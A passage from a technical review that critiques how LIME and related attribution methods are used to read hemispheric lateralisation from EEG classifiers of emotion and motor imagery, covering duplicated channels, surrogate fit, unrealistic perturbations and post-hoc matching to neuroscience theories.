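LIME explained the emotion that the classifier predicted on each trial. If the team grouped trials by true emotion, the anger map would average 30 explanations, of which only 4 explain a prediction of anger and 9 explain a prediction of sadness. If the team grouped trials by predicted emotion, each map would explain a single output, but in 26 of the 30 trials in the anger map, people were copying a different facial expression. The surprise map would average explanations from 12 trials, 10 of them misclassified.

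(The running text of the 2024 paper credits surprise with 33.3%, but in the matrix that figure belongs to fear, and surprise has 6.7%.)

Restricting the maps to correct trials would leave 4 trials for anger and 2 for surprise. A better approach would be to explain one output, such as the probability of anger, on all 180 trials. One could then compare the scores on the 30 trials where people copied an angry face with those on the other 150.

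### Three signals that enter the network twice

Both branches receive the Fz and Cz signals, but LIME scores each branch's copy separately. Since the copies are identical, a difference between their scores can't come from the brain. The network may use the copies differently because its branches have separate weights. LIME's random sampling and the team's rescaling could also make the scores differ.

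The re-referencing formula creates a third duplicate. Subtracting the average of the two mastoid signals from each of them gives:

A1 − (A1 + A2)/2 = (A1 − A2)/2

A2 − (A1 + A2)/2 = −(A1 − A2)/2

One result is the other turned upside down, which doesn't change the strength of the signal at any frequency. The 2025 study describes the network's input as magnitudes, meaning strengths without timing. So if the code follows the formula, A1 and A2 enter the network as identical spectra. The two branches together receive 22 spectra, only 19 of which are distinct.

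The study therefore contains an unplanned control. The team notes that the right-hand scores for Cz and Fz vary more across emotions than "their left counterparts". But the left and right scores for these electrodes come from the same two signals, so a difference between the brain's hemispheres can't explain why one set varies more.

The pairs Cz–Cz and Fz–Fz also serve as a control for the correlations, because each pair contains two copies of the same signal. For sadness, the 2025 study reports "moderate symmetry" for these pairs and discusses it as a finding about central regions. If the network and LIME treated the two copies alike, each correlation would be 1. A moderate value means that LIME often marked one copy as relevant and the other as irrelevant on the same trial. The study also finds a lower correlation at the back of the head in sadness and suggests that visual processing is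 unbalanced. The lower correlation would support this only if it were clearly below the correlations for identical signals.

The duplicates also provide a baseline for judging differences on the head maps. Suppose F4 scored 0.15 more than F3 for joy, but the two copies of Fz differed by 0.20. The gap between F3 and F4 would then be no larger than one that arises without any difference in the brain. If the copies differed by only 0.02, the gap would be better evidence of a brain difference, though it could still come from muscles. Three pairs are too few for a precise baseline, but the team already has the scores and could publish the comparison without running anything new.

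LIME also alters the two copies independently, although they are always equal in a real recording. Suppose the network adds 0.3 × (left copy of Fz − right copy of Fz) to its output for joy. This term is zero on every real trial, but a version of LIME that measures slopes would still give the copies coefficients of +0.3 and −0.3. Fz could therefore look important on both sides even though the term has no effect on any real prediction. Training does little to remove such a term for the same reason. Altering both copies together and giving each physical electrode a single score would fix this.

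The duplication may also affect how the study interprets Fz. The team found Fz relevant for most emotions and suggested that it acts as a "bilateral integrator" in emotional processing. But the network receives Fz through both branches, and the head map shows it at only one point. If the map adds Fz's scores from the two branches, the duplication alone would help Fz stand out.

### How many features did LIME have to score?

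In this study, LIME's surrogate has one coefficient for every frequency bin of every spectrum. Neither paper states the number of bins, but we can estimate it from the length of the recording. A Fourier transform of a 15-second recording produces 15 bins per hertz, and a shorter recording produces proportionally fewer. The explained network may have used a shorter recording, because a network trained on only the second eighth of each trial also reached 28.9% on the validation set. The table assumes 22 spectra and 300 readings a second, which can capture frequencies up to 150 Hz.

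| Recording used | Frequencies kept | Bins per spectrum | Features | Altered copies per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth (1.9 s) | 1–50 Hz | 92 | 2,024 | 2.5 |
| One eighth (1.9 s) | 0–150 Hz | 282 | 6,204 | 0.8 |
| Whole trial (15 s) | 1–50 Hz | 736 | 16,192 | 0.3 |
| Whole trial (15 s) | 0–150 Hz | 2,251 | 49,522 | 0.1 |

The 2024 paper links to public code, which should show the number for the original network. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) notes that 5,000 copies is LIME's default, so the choice is probably unrelated to the number of features.

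In three of the four cases there are fewer copies than features. Infinitely many weighted sums can then fit the network's outputs on the copies exactly, and LIME's penalty determines which one it returns. The default ridge penalty favours small coefficients spread over many features. *BayLIME* (2020), which describes a Bayesian version of LIME, uses all the features only when there are more copies than features, and otherwise keeps the top five. Freire-Obregón and colleagues don't report how many features they kept. If they kept ten, at most ten of the 22 spectra could have a nonzero score on any one trial.

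Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that ignored features score zero also offers little reassurance here, because it assumes a large number of copies, and 0.3 copies per feature is not large.

Having so many features also undermines the claim that the explanation is local. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) points out that, with very many features, all copies are about equally far from the original, so LIME can't give nearby copies more weight. With 16,192 features and LIME's default four-bin sampling, every copy would differ from the trial on about 75% of its features, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Under the default neighbourhood width, practically all 5,000 weights would lie within 1% of their average. The surrogate would describe the network's behaviour on recordings with three quarters of their features changed.

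The team describes the copies as sampled around the original input, so they may have used another setting. The notes in *lime tabular*, the part of the LIME program that handles tables, list an option to draw values from a bell curve centred on the trial being explained. A bell curve extends below zero, so some copies would contain negative signal strengths, which are impossible in a spectrum.

The head maps could still be more than noise. Each electrode's score averages many coefficients, and each map averages many trials, so random errors partly cancel. An electrode's average could be quite stable even if its individual coefficients were nearly worthless. The team could check this simply by running LIME again with new random copies and seeing whether the same side scored higher.

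### Correlated scores and synchrony

The 2025 study also compared the hemispheres using 11 pairs of matching electrodes, such as F3 and F4. For each trial, the team converted each electrode's LIME score to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't. They then correlated the paired electrodes' values across the trials of each emotion. The correlations were higher for joy and surprise than for fear and disgust. In their conclusions, the team describe the higher correlations as "higher inter-hemispheric synchrony".

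In EEG research, synchrony refers to the timing of signals, such as whether the rhythms at two electrodes rise and fall together. The network's input consists of magnitudes, which contain no timing information. The correlations also compare LIME's explanations, not brain signals. A high value for F3 and F4 means that LIME tends to mark both electrodes as relevant on the same trials, which can happen even if the timing of the two signals is unrelated.

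The correlation isn't a good measure of lateralisation in the scores either. If LIME marks both electrodes on 24 of 30 trials, only F3 on three and only F4 on another three, each electrode is relevant on 90% of trials, so the two sides are balanced. Yet the correlation is (24 × 0 − 3 × 3)/(27 × 3) = −0.11, and the study treats negative values as a sign of asymmetry. If LIME instead marks F3 on every trial and F4 on none, the asymmetry is as large as possible, but the correlation is undefined because neither series varies.

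Correlations can also arise because the network's predictions vary between trials. Suppose LIME marks both F3 and F4 whenever the network predicts joy, and neither when it predicts anything else. In the 2024 results, the network predicted joy on 16 of the 30 joy trials, so F3 and F4 would have a correlation of 1 across all 30, but only because the network's predictions varied.

Some large correlations could also arise by chance. With 30 independent trials, two unrelated series have a correlation beyond ±0.36 about 5% of the time. Eleven pairs and six emotions make 66 correlations, so about three would be that large by chance if all the series were unrelated. If the mastoid spectra are identical, 18 of the 66 compare a signal with its own duplicate.

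### Which checks the study reports

The table sorts the evidence in both papers by the four links between an electrode map and the brain.

| Link | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 5,000 altered copies per explanation | How well the surrogate fits; whether repeated runs agree |
| Dependence | LIME scores for each electrode | How the output changes when someone removes an electrode or a whole branch |
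| Mechanism | The network's layout | Any measurement of what the trained branches compute |
| Brain | Accuracy on new people; comparison with earlier neuroscience | Tests that separate brain signals from muscle signals; results for each person |

Some of these checks take little effort. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, which applies LIME to energy systems, reports both the surrogate's fit and its stability over repeated runs. The runs agreed closely for fault detection but less closely for some predictions of energy use, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

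Freire-Obregón and colleagues describe their explanations as "statistically robust and generalizable across subjects", but they report no significance test for the maps and no breakdown by person. A reader therefore can't tell whether "right for joy" holds for nine of the ten validation participants or for three with large scores. The study is a 13-page workshop paper, which leaves little room for such results.

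The hidden test set gives modest evidence that the recordings contain information, whatever its source, about which face a new person is copying. The 2025 study shows how to run LIME on a network with two separate inputs, by flattening them into one list and restoring their shape before each query. The team also used LIME to explain trials from people outside the training set. They recorded the true emotion, the prediction and the class probabilities alongside each explanation, so they could redraw the maps by true or predicted emotion, and for each participant separately.

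## How much does a match with known brain lateralisation prove?

A match between an electrode map and neuroscience is strong evidence only if neuroscience predicts a particular side and the map would probably have looked different had the network used other signals. The prediction is fairly firm for hand movements and much weaker for emotions.

### The fall in power over motor cortex

At rest, many neurons in the motor cortex and neighbouring sensory areas are active in step. This produces the mu rhythm, which has a frequency of about 9 to 13 Hz. When a person plans, makes or imagines a hand movement, the neurons fall out of step and the rhythm's power drops. Researchers call this drop event-related desynchronisation.

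Pfurtscheller, Brunner and colleagues (2006), in *Mu rhythm (de)synchronization and EEG single-trial classification of different motor imagery tasks*, recorded nine right-handed people with 60 electrodes. The participants imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue, 60 times each. The team used a measure from Pfurtscheller and Lopes da Silva's review *Event-related EEG/MEG synchronization and desynchronization* (1999):

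change = 100 × (power during the task − power before the cue) / power before the cue

If mu power at C3 falls from 8 to 5, the change is −37.5%. Mu power fell during hand imagery in all nine people, and the drop was clearly larger on the side of the brain opposite the imagined hand. Imagining a foot or tongue movement often raised mu power over the hand area. Trocellier and colleagues add that beta power also drops during hand imagery, then rises when the imagery ends. The expected pattern for hand imagery therefore includes a location, a frequency range and a direction of change, and researchers can check it in each participant without training a network.

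However, contralateral dominance still leaves room for a smaller drop on the same side as the hand, called the ipsilateral component. Its size varies a lot. In one of Pfurtscheller and colleagues' participants, power fell at C3, Cz and C4 whichever movement the person imagined. (The paper's table of individual results gives participants 7, 8 and 9 exactly the same figures as participants 1, 2 and 3, presumably by mistake, so the variation it shows may come from only six people.)

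Other studies describe similar cases. *Discrepancy between inter- and intra-subject variability in EEG-based motor imagery brain-computer interface* reports a participant whose mu power fell on both sides, and finds much more variation between people than between one person's sessions. In *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs*, one of four participants had a strong drop on both sides that was similar for either hand. Another had only weak lateralisation, yet many of the classifiers still worked satisfactorily. *Effects of handedness on brain oscillatory activity during imagery and execution* puts its group averages in a supplement because averaging cancelled out the individual patterns.

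The ipsilateral side can also be useful to a classifier. According to *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users*, the best indicators of how well someone can control a computer by motor imagery are a contralateral drop in power and an ipsilateral rise. A network that relied on the ipsilateral electrode could therefore be using real motor signals, even though its map would not match the textbook pattern of lateralisation.

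### Electrodes that pick up both sides

Because of volume conduction, C4 records some activity from the left hemisphere. The choice of reference can add to this mixing. Suppose the left motor cortex produces a rhythm with an amplitude of 10 microvolts at C3, 0 at C4 and 3 at the left mastoid. If the left mastoid is the reference, C3 reads 10 − 3 = 7 and C4 reads 0 − 3 = −3. Power depends on the square of the amplitude, so C4 shows a rhythm with a power of 9. When the rhythm stops, power drops at both electrodes, so a network could detect a change in the left hemisphere from C4 alone.

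Pfurtscheller and colleagues recorded against the left mastoid, then subtracted from each electrode's signal the average of its four nearest neighbours. This removes the reference's voltage, which all five electrodes share, and any field that reaches them equally. The emotion study kept the average of the two mastoids as its reference, so whatever the mastoids pick up enters the signal of every electrode on both sides.

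### Theories of emotional lateralisation

Neuroscientists have proposed several accounts of how the hemispheres divide emotional processing. In the right-hemisphere theory, the right hemisphere is dominant for all emotions. *Classifying human emotions in HRI* summarises the valence theory as the view that the left frontal area is involved in positive emotions such as joy, and the right frontal area in negative ones such as fear and disgust.

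The approach-withdrawal theory links the sides to motivation instead. *Mindfulness-Based Intervention Effects on EEG and Executive Functions* describes greater left frontal activity as a sign of a tendency to approach or engage with something, and less left frontal activity as a sign of withdrawal or a weaker urge to approach. This theory usually gives the same predictions as the valence theory, because people tend to approach what they find pleasant. The main exception is anger, which is unpleasant but often drives people towards its target, so supporters of the approach-withdrawal theory generally expect it to come with greater left frontal activity.

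Much of the research on these two theories uses frontal alpha asymmetry, an index closely associated with the psychologist Richard Davidson. A common version is:

asymmetry = ln(alpha power at F4) − ln(alpha power at F3)

Alpha is a rhythm of roughly 8 to 13 Hz. *Group-specific associations among sleep quality, depressive symptoms, and frontal alpha asymmetry* explains that researchers usually treat lower alpha power as a sign of a more active cortex. If alpha power is 12 at F4, on the right, and 10 at F3, on the left, the index is ln(12) − ln(10) = 0.18, which suggests more activity on the left. *Infant frontal alpha asymmetry predicts social attention and transdiagnostic risk* links greater left activity to appetitive motivation, and greater right activity to withdrawal and feelings such as fear or sadness.

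Researchers disagree about how far to trust the index. The mindfulness review cites work that calls it a reliable marker of mood, whereas the sleep study says its reliability, stability and clinical specificity remain in dispute. The mindfulness review also says alpha doesn't seem to change when people experience or regulate an emotion. If that is right, frontal alpha would be a poor guide to a 15-second trial in which someone copies a facial expression.

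### Scoring the emotion study

In their conclusions, Freire-Obregón and colleagues link each of five emotions to one side of the brain. The table compares these links with the three theories, with anger classed as an approach emotion.

| Emotion | Side in the study | Right-hemisphere theory | Valence theory | Approach-withdrawal theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Left | Right: no match | Right: no match | Right: no match |
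| Fear | Left | Right: no match | Right: no match | Right: no match |
| Joy | Right | Right: match | Left: no match | Left: no match |
| Anger | Right | Right: match | Right: match | Left: no match |
| Disgust | Right | Right: match | Right: match | Right: match |
| Total | | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Assigning each emotion to a hemisphere by coin toss would match any one theory on 2.5 emotions on average. The theories agree with each other about sadness, fear and disgust, but the study contradicts them on sadness and fear. It matches them on disgust, though only weakly, because another part of the paper describes disgust as more balanced.

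The right-hemisphere theory fits best, but a good fit is easy to find if you pick the best of three theories after seeing the results. Five emotions can be assigned to two sides in 32 ways. At least one of the three theories matches three or more emotions in 25 of these (78%), and four or more in 13 (41%). A single theory named in advance would match four or more in only 19%.

The study's frontal result for joy is on the opposite side from the one the valence and approach-withdrawal theories predict. The result for anger matches the valence theory, but anger's highest scores are towards the back of the head, where the theory as described above makes no prediction.

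When the scores for joy correlate strongly between the hemispheres, the team uses a fourth expectation, citing evidence that positive emotions involve both sides more evenly. As with fear, any result for joy could therefore have agreed with some part of the literature.

### High scores and high activity

A network can rely on an electrode because activity there falls, but the table treats a high LIME score on one side as a sign of more brain activity there. Suppose joy lowers alpha power at F3 and leaves F4 unchanged. A network could detect joy from the low power at F3, from the high power at F4 relative to F3, or by subtracting one from the other and depending on both equally. The brain's asymmetry is the same in each case, but the LIME map could show higher scores on the left, the right or neither side.

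A match is even easier to find if a high score can mean either more or less activity, because a researcher can then reverse any theory's predictions. With five emotions, either the original or the reversed predictions must match at least three. The approach-withdrawal theory's original predictions match the side found in the study for only one emotion, while its reversed predictions match for four.

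### Two papers with opposite maps

Hand imagery has a much firmer expected pattern, yet two papers report opposite maps and both call them consistent with neurophysiology.

Bang and Lee (2021), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Subject-Independent Motor Imagery Classification*, trained a network on eight people and tested it on a ninth, rotating through all nine. Its average accuracy was 68.13%, where guessing would give 50%. They explained its outputs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among its inputs by working backwards one layer at a time. The left hemisphere had high relevance when people imagined moving the left hand, and the right hemisphere when they imagined moving the right hand. Bang and Lee say this agrees with existing knowledge because C3 and C4 are the most important electrodes for motor imagery. The importance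 of these electrodes is a reason to expect high relevance near both, but it doesn't explain why C3, on the left, should matter more for the left hand.

They also found similar maps for people whose trials the network classified well (88.19% for the best) and badly (55.56% for the worst), and take this as support. However, the maps include only correctly classified trials, so the network classified every trial in the left-hand map as "left". The map shows what pushes the network towards "left", and it can look much the same for a person whose imagery the network barely detects.

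Siam, Showrov and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive benchmarking and explainable machine learning analysis of EEG imagery activity recognition*, used LIME on a classifier that sorted recordings into left-hand imagery, right-hand imagery and no activity. The classifier was built from many randomised decision trees. In the LIME chart for the left hand, the right-side electrodes F4 and FC6 had the dominant positive influence. In the chart for the right hand, the left-side electrodes F3, FC5, F7 and AF3 did. The team concludes that "the classifier's decisions align with known neurophysiological patterns".

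This map has the expected sides, but other results in the paper make it less convincing:

- The headset has 14 electrodes and lacks C3 and C4, so the classifier had no signal from the usual positions over the hand areas.
- A second explanation method, SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, picked out F7, FC6 and AF3 for the left hand. F7 and AF3 are on the left. (The paper at one point places AF3 on the right.)
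- The most important electrodes overall were at the back of the head. The team warns that these may reflect people seeing the arrow that told them which hand to imagine moving.
- The classifier reached 91.88% when the same four people supplied the training and test data, but 35.36% on a person it had not trained on, where guessing would give 33.33%.

The last result suggests that the classifier learned mostly person-specific patterns. These patterns could include motor signals, which also differ between people, but a contralateral drop that most people share should have helped the classifier at least somewhat with a new person.

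The two maps might still describe classifiers that use the same motor signal. The EEG reference probably doesn't explain why the maps differ, because Bang and Lee used a local average reference, which compares each electrode with nearby ones and so is unlikely to swap the hemispheres. The explanation method could matter more. Methods differ in the values they compare the trial with, and that choice can reverse a score's sign, as it did with LIME's substitute signals.

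Take an invented classifier whose score for "left hand" is the power at C3 minus the power at C4. Power is 10 at both electrodes during rest. Imagining a movement lowers it to 4 on the contralateral side and to 9 on the ipsilateral side. On a left-hand trial, C3 is therefore 9, C4 is 4, and the classifier's score is 5. An explanation method that compares each electrode with a fixed value would divide that 5 as follows:

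| Value used for comparison | Score for C3 (left) | Score for C4 (right) | Higher side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero power | +9 | −4 | Left |
| Average of left- and right-hand trials (6.5) | +2.5 | +2.5 | Neither |
| Average that also includes rest trials (7.67) | +1.33 | +3.67 | Right |
| Power at rest (10) | −1 | +6 | Right |

In its basic form, LRP scores each input of a linear classifier as its weight times its value, which in effect compares the value with zero. Tabular LIME roughly compares the trial with the rest of the training data, and a third of Siam and colleagues' data was "no activity". So LRP could favour the left hemisphere and LIME the right, even if both classifiers detected the same contralateral drop. The same reasoning would apply to Bang and Lee's inputs, the highest and lowest voltages in each trial, because both shrink towards zero when a rhythm weakens.

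This is only one possible explanation, since a mirrored plot or swapped labels would also account for Bang and Lee's result. They could test this explanation by recomputing their scores with the average trial as the comparison and checking whether the higher side changes. Siam and colleagues would need a different classifier to run LRP-style calculations, because LRP as Bang and Lee used it requires a neural network's layers.

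If the explanation is right, the side the map highlights depends on the explanation method as well as on the brain. Researchers would then have to work out which side their method should highlight before counting either as a match.

### What a match is worth

Under Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the network uses motor signals by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a match if the network uses motor signals, divided by the probability of a match if it doesn't.

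Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the network uses motor signals, or odds of 1 to 1. If a match has a probability of 0.9 when the network uses them and 0.6 when it doesn't, seeing a match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The table compares this case with a stricter and a looser definition of a match. All the probabilities are illustrative.

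| What counts as a match | Probability with motor signals | Probability without | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score at the one electrode named in advance | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |
| Higher scores on the expected side | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% | 20% |
| Any left-right difference near the motor cortex | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% | 17% |

A looser definition makes a match easier to get and less informative. In the two looser cases, a mismatch changes our belief far more than a match does. Repeated matches in different papers add less evidence than the ratio suggests, because many papers use the same datasets and journals may be less likely to publish mismatches.

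A probability of 0.6 without motor signals, higher than the 0.5 from a random choice of side, is plausible because other signals also follow the left-right instruction. Trocellier and colleagues found that the brain's response to the arrow was also contralateral in their 27-electrode dataset, about 0.2 seconds after the arrow appeared. A network could use that response and still produce higher scores on the expected side.

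They tested how much this matters by training networks on two windows of equal length, one starting when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later. Accuracy was higher with the earlier window, by 12.6 percentage points for DeepConvNet, a convolutional network, and by 8.9 points for REVE, a larger network pretrained on recordings from more than 25,000 people. With the earlier window, the attribution maps highlighted electrodes P3 and P4, behind the motor strip, within the first half-second. With the later window, they highlighted C3 and C4, and the scores were spread over the whole trial.

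Looking only at electrodes near the motor cortex would not have solved the problem. When the team removed P3, Pz and P4, DeepConvNet still reached 84.3% with the earlier window and 75.1% with the later one. The team thinks volume conduction had carried the visual response to other electrodes. The remaining electrodes in that dataset all lie over frontal, central and neighbouring areas, so a map of this network could only highlight more plausible-looking places, even though the network was still using the response to the arrow.

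### The best case for checking plausibility

The same experiment shows why researchers should still compare maps with neurophysiology. The high scores at P3 and P4 didn't fit motor imagery, and this mismatch showed that the network would probably fail outside the laboratory, where people have no arrow to show them what to imagine. Researchers who compared only accuracy would have chosen the worse window.

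Checking the timing as well made the comparison more demanding. The drop in mu power should last throughout the imagery, whereas the visual response to the arrow is brief, so a network that uses the arrow is unlikely to match both the expected place and the expected time. The team averaged its maps over both hands, so they don't test lateralisation. Predictions about frequency would help in a similar way. Siam and colleagues' classifier relied mainly on the beta and delta bands, and very little on alpha, which covers most of the mu range. The reliance on beta fits the textbook account of imagined movement, but the weak role of alpha is harder to reconcile with it.

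A researcher could also measure how much each participant's mu power drops at C3 and C4 for each hand, and use that to predict their map before running the explanation method. Someone with a strong drop on both sides should get a less lopsided map than someone with a clear contralateral drop. If both people got the same textbook map, that would count against the claim that the network follows their motor rhythms. Noise unrelated to the motor rhythm would be unlikely to reproduce the predicted differences between people.

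A plausible map is less convincing when it is obtained by restricting which electrodes the network receives. Rajpura and Meena (2024), in *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, trained networks to tell left-fist from right-fist trials, combining real and imagined movements. They used GradCAM, which scores parts of the input using the network's internal activations and how strongly its output responds to small changes in them (the gradients). Only 16 of 109 people met the minimum accuracy for the analysis.

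| Electrodes used for training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 64 | 72.60% |
| 21 near motor cortex | 70.85% |
| 17 with the highest GradCAM relevance | 66.63% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between networks given 64 electrodes and those given 21, but GradCAM highlighted very different electrodes in the two cases. The contralateral pattern appeared when the networks received only the 21 motor electrodes. Those networks couldn't highlight anything outside the motor area, so high scores there are not evidence of what they learned, although the side on which the scores were high could be.

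The GradCAM selection did worse than the motor electrodes chosen from neuroscience, even though GradCAM had supposedly identified the electrodes that mattered most to the network. Part of the gap may come from using 17 electrodes instead of 21. But for one participant, accuracy on right-fist trials was 42.5% with the GradCAM electrodes and 80% with the motor electrodes, and a difference of four electrodes seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

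### Measuring the distance to a target map

Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance*, replace the visual judgement of a match with a number. Earth mover's distance treats the scores on a map as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to rearrange them into a target map:

distance = Σ Cᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from position i to position j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them. The solution is the set of amounts T that minimises the total cost.

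Measuring distance, unlike counting shared electrodes, penalises near misses less than distant ones. Suppose the target is C4 in the row C3, C1, Cz, C2, C4. If one map puts all its weight on C2 and another puts it all on C3, neither shares an electrode with the target, but their distances from it are 1 and 4 steps.

The team marked the 21 most relevant of 64 electrodes for each of three classifiers, and compared them with a target of 21 electrodes near the motor cortex:

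| Classifier | Accuracy with all electrodes | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance to mean | 73.63% | 7.16 |
| EEG Conformer | 68.64% | 8.93 |
| EEGNet | 67.02% | 9.29 |

The first classifier compares the covariance between electrodes in a trial with each class's average and picks the closest class. The other two are neural networks. More accurate classifiers had maps closer to the target, which Rajpura and colleagues take as support for the measure. But with only three classifiers, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in six. The team also chose the 14 participants by the first classifier's accuracy. They used GradCAM scores to find the relevant electrodes for the networks but a different method for the first classifier, so the comparison mixes differences between classifiers with differences between explanation methods.

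Without the distance for 21 randomly drawn electrodes as a baseline, it is hard to say whether a distance of 7.16 indicates a good match or only a better one than 9.29.

The measure also can't test lateralisation in this form, because it uses the same target for both hands. If the target is symmetrical, a map and its mirror image are the same distance from it, so Bang and Lee's map would score just as well with its sides reversed. A separate target for each hand would fix this. For the left hand, the researcher would measure the map's distance from the right and left motor electrodes, and the prediction would fail if the map were closer to the left ones.

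## Does the surrogate copy the classifier accurately and repeatably?

Comparing a LIME map with neuroscience is useful only if the LIME scores describe the classifier. The surrogate may disagree with the classifier, the altered copies may be recordings that no head could produce, or the scores may change when someone repeats the analysis with new random copies or another method. These problems need separate tests. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tested LIME in an experiment with California house prices. LIME gave almost the same scores on every run, but its surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation in the model's outputs.

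### Measuring agreement

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures disagreement as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs:

D = average of (g(z) − f(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy z, and g(z) is the surrogate's output for the same copy. If the surrogate is off by 0.1 on every copy, D is 0.01.

A small D can be misleading when the classifier's output hardly varies. Suppose the probability is 0.10 on half the copies and 0.20 on the other half. A constant guess of 0.15 has a D of only 0.0025, even though it contains no information about any electrode. Burger therefore also compares the surrogate with a constant guess:

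skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(constant guess)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the classifier, 0 means it does no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means it does worse. If the guess is the classifier's average output over the same copies, skill equals R-squared. Researchers call it local R-squared when the copies surround a single trial.

Both measures depend on which copies go into the average. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 locations where its probability was close to 0.5. Each surrogate learned from 3,000 copies made by adding random noise to one of these points, and Burger scored it on 4,500 new ones:

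| Distance from the explained point | Share of copies | D | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All copies | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

D is twice as large near the explained point as over the whole neighbourhood. The difference doesn't show in the overall figure because few copies lie close to the point. At the explained points themselves, the surrogate's probability differed from the classifier's by 0.19 on average. This is a hard case because the boundary between the crescents curves where the surrogate has to be accurate. The gap might be smaller for inputs that the classifier is sure about.

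With more features, almost no copies are close to the original. If Burger had used the same noise with 21 features instead of two, fewer than one copy in a billion billion would have been within 0.3 of the original. An R-squared for such copies would contain no information about the area close to the trial. A researcher can solve this by making a second set of copies with much less noise, used only for scoring.

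The surrogate also has to be scored on copies that were not used to fit it. With fewer copies than features, as may have happened in the emotion study, a weighted sum can reach an R-squared of 1 on the copies it was fitted to, even if the network's outputs are random numbers.

### Altered recordings that no head could produce

A surrogate can agree closely with the classifier on inputs that would never occur. Burger tested this with US census records, using five numerical features that included capital gains and capital losses, neither of which can be negative. Adding random noise to copies of the records produced impossible ones 72.9% of the time. If a person has zero for both, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of copies. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help (73.2%), because a bell curve centred on zero still extends below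 it. Sampling from the real records of similar people never produced an impossible record.

Those percentages are for plain noise, not for LIME. Only 0.2% of the copies from LIME's sampler broke a physical rule, but that test used a different set of six features, which left out capital gains and losses. A detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies, compared with 10.1% of real records. LIME draws each feature separately, so it can pair "husband" with "never married".

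Independent noise is most likely to produce unusual pairs of values when features are strongly correlated. For the radius and perimeter of breast tumours, which have a correlation of 0.998, Burger found that independent noise gave unusual pairs 66.4% of the time. Noise that preserved the correlation cut this to 11.7%. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, the rate was about 7% with either kind of noise.

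EEG electrodes are closer to the first case. *Spatial Neighboring Scattering Transform* (2026) reports average correlations between electrodes of 0.981 to 0.995 in raw recordings from nine people, and 0.749 to 0.881 after removing eye signals. In *Prior-Guided Frequency-Calibrated Virtual EEG Channel Inference from Four Frontal Electrodes* (2026), a network reconstructed the signal at F4 from four other electrodes with a correlation of 0.908 to the real signal.

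If LIME flattens the signal at F4 but not at the neighbouring electrodes, it creates a gap in a field that normally varies smoothly across the scalp. LIME's scores then partly describe how the classifier responds to something like a loose electrode.

### Credit that moves across the head

Two surrogates can fit a classifier equally well but rank its features differently. In another experiment, Burger explained one type of model (a random forest trained on six census features) for 250 people, changing only how LIME obtained the copies for its surrogate. Five of the procedures resampled or shuffled the records of 150 similar people. Their surrogates fitted almost equally well, with a D between 0.0064 and 0.0066 on real people whose records were not used to fit them. Yet the top-ranked feature changed for 8% of people when Burger drew a new sample, and for 20% when Burger shuffled every feature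 separately.

With LIME's own sampler, D rose to 0.0172 and the top feature differed for 90% of people. That sampler differs from the other five in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused these results.

When electrodes are correlated, this kind of swap reduces the surrogate's fit only a little. Suppose a classifier's output rises and falls with the signal at F3, on the left, and does not depend on F4, on the right. The table shows the best R-squared that each of three surrogates could reach on realistic recordings, for different strengths of correlation between the two signals.

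| Electrodes in the surrogate | Correlation 0.95 | Correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| F3 only (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F3 and F4 equally | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| F4 only (wrong side) | 0.90 | 0.64 |

At a correlation of 0.95, a surrogate that puts all the weight on the wrong side of the head still has an R-squared of 0.90, which most readers would consider a good fit. Correlations this high are most likely between close neighbours, but they can also occur between electrodes on opposite sides of the midline. *Spatial Neighboring Scattering Transform* cites earlier work in which volume conduction alone caused appreciable correlation between electrodes 10 to 12 cm apart. F3 and F4 are about 10 cm apart on a typical adult head.

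LIME's usual copies would expose the wrong surrogate because they alter F3 and F4 independently, but this also makes them unrealistic. Keeping the natural correlation between the two electrodes makes the copies realistic, but the electrodes are then hard to tell apart. The researcher therefore has to choose based on the question being asked. Independent changes can help show which electrode the network responds to, as long as its behaviour on unrealistic inputs is acceptable evidence. Realistic copies are better for studying how the network behaves on real recordings, though a score for a single electrode then means little.

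One compromise is to treat a cluster of neighbouring electrodes as one feature. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) found that LIME's consistency between runs depended more on how researchers divided a scanned page into features than on anything else they varied. Regions that followed the document's layout gave steadier results than many irregular fragments. For EEG, one feature might be all the electrodes over the left motor area and another all those over the right. The map would lose detail, but a claim about lateralisation only requires comparing the two sides. Electric fields that cross the midline would still blur that comparison.

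### Why repeated runs differ

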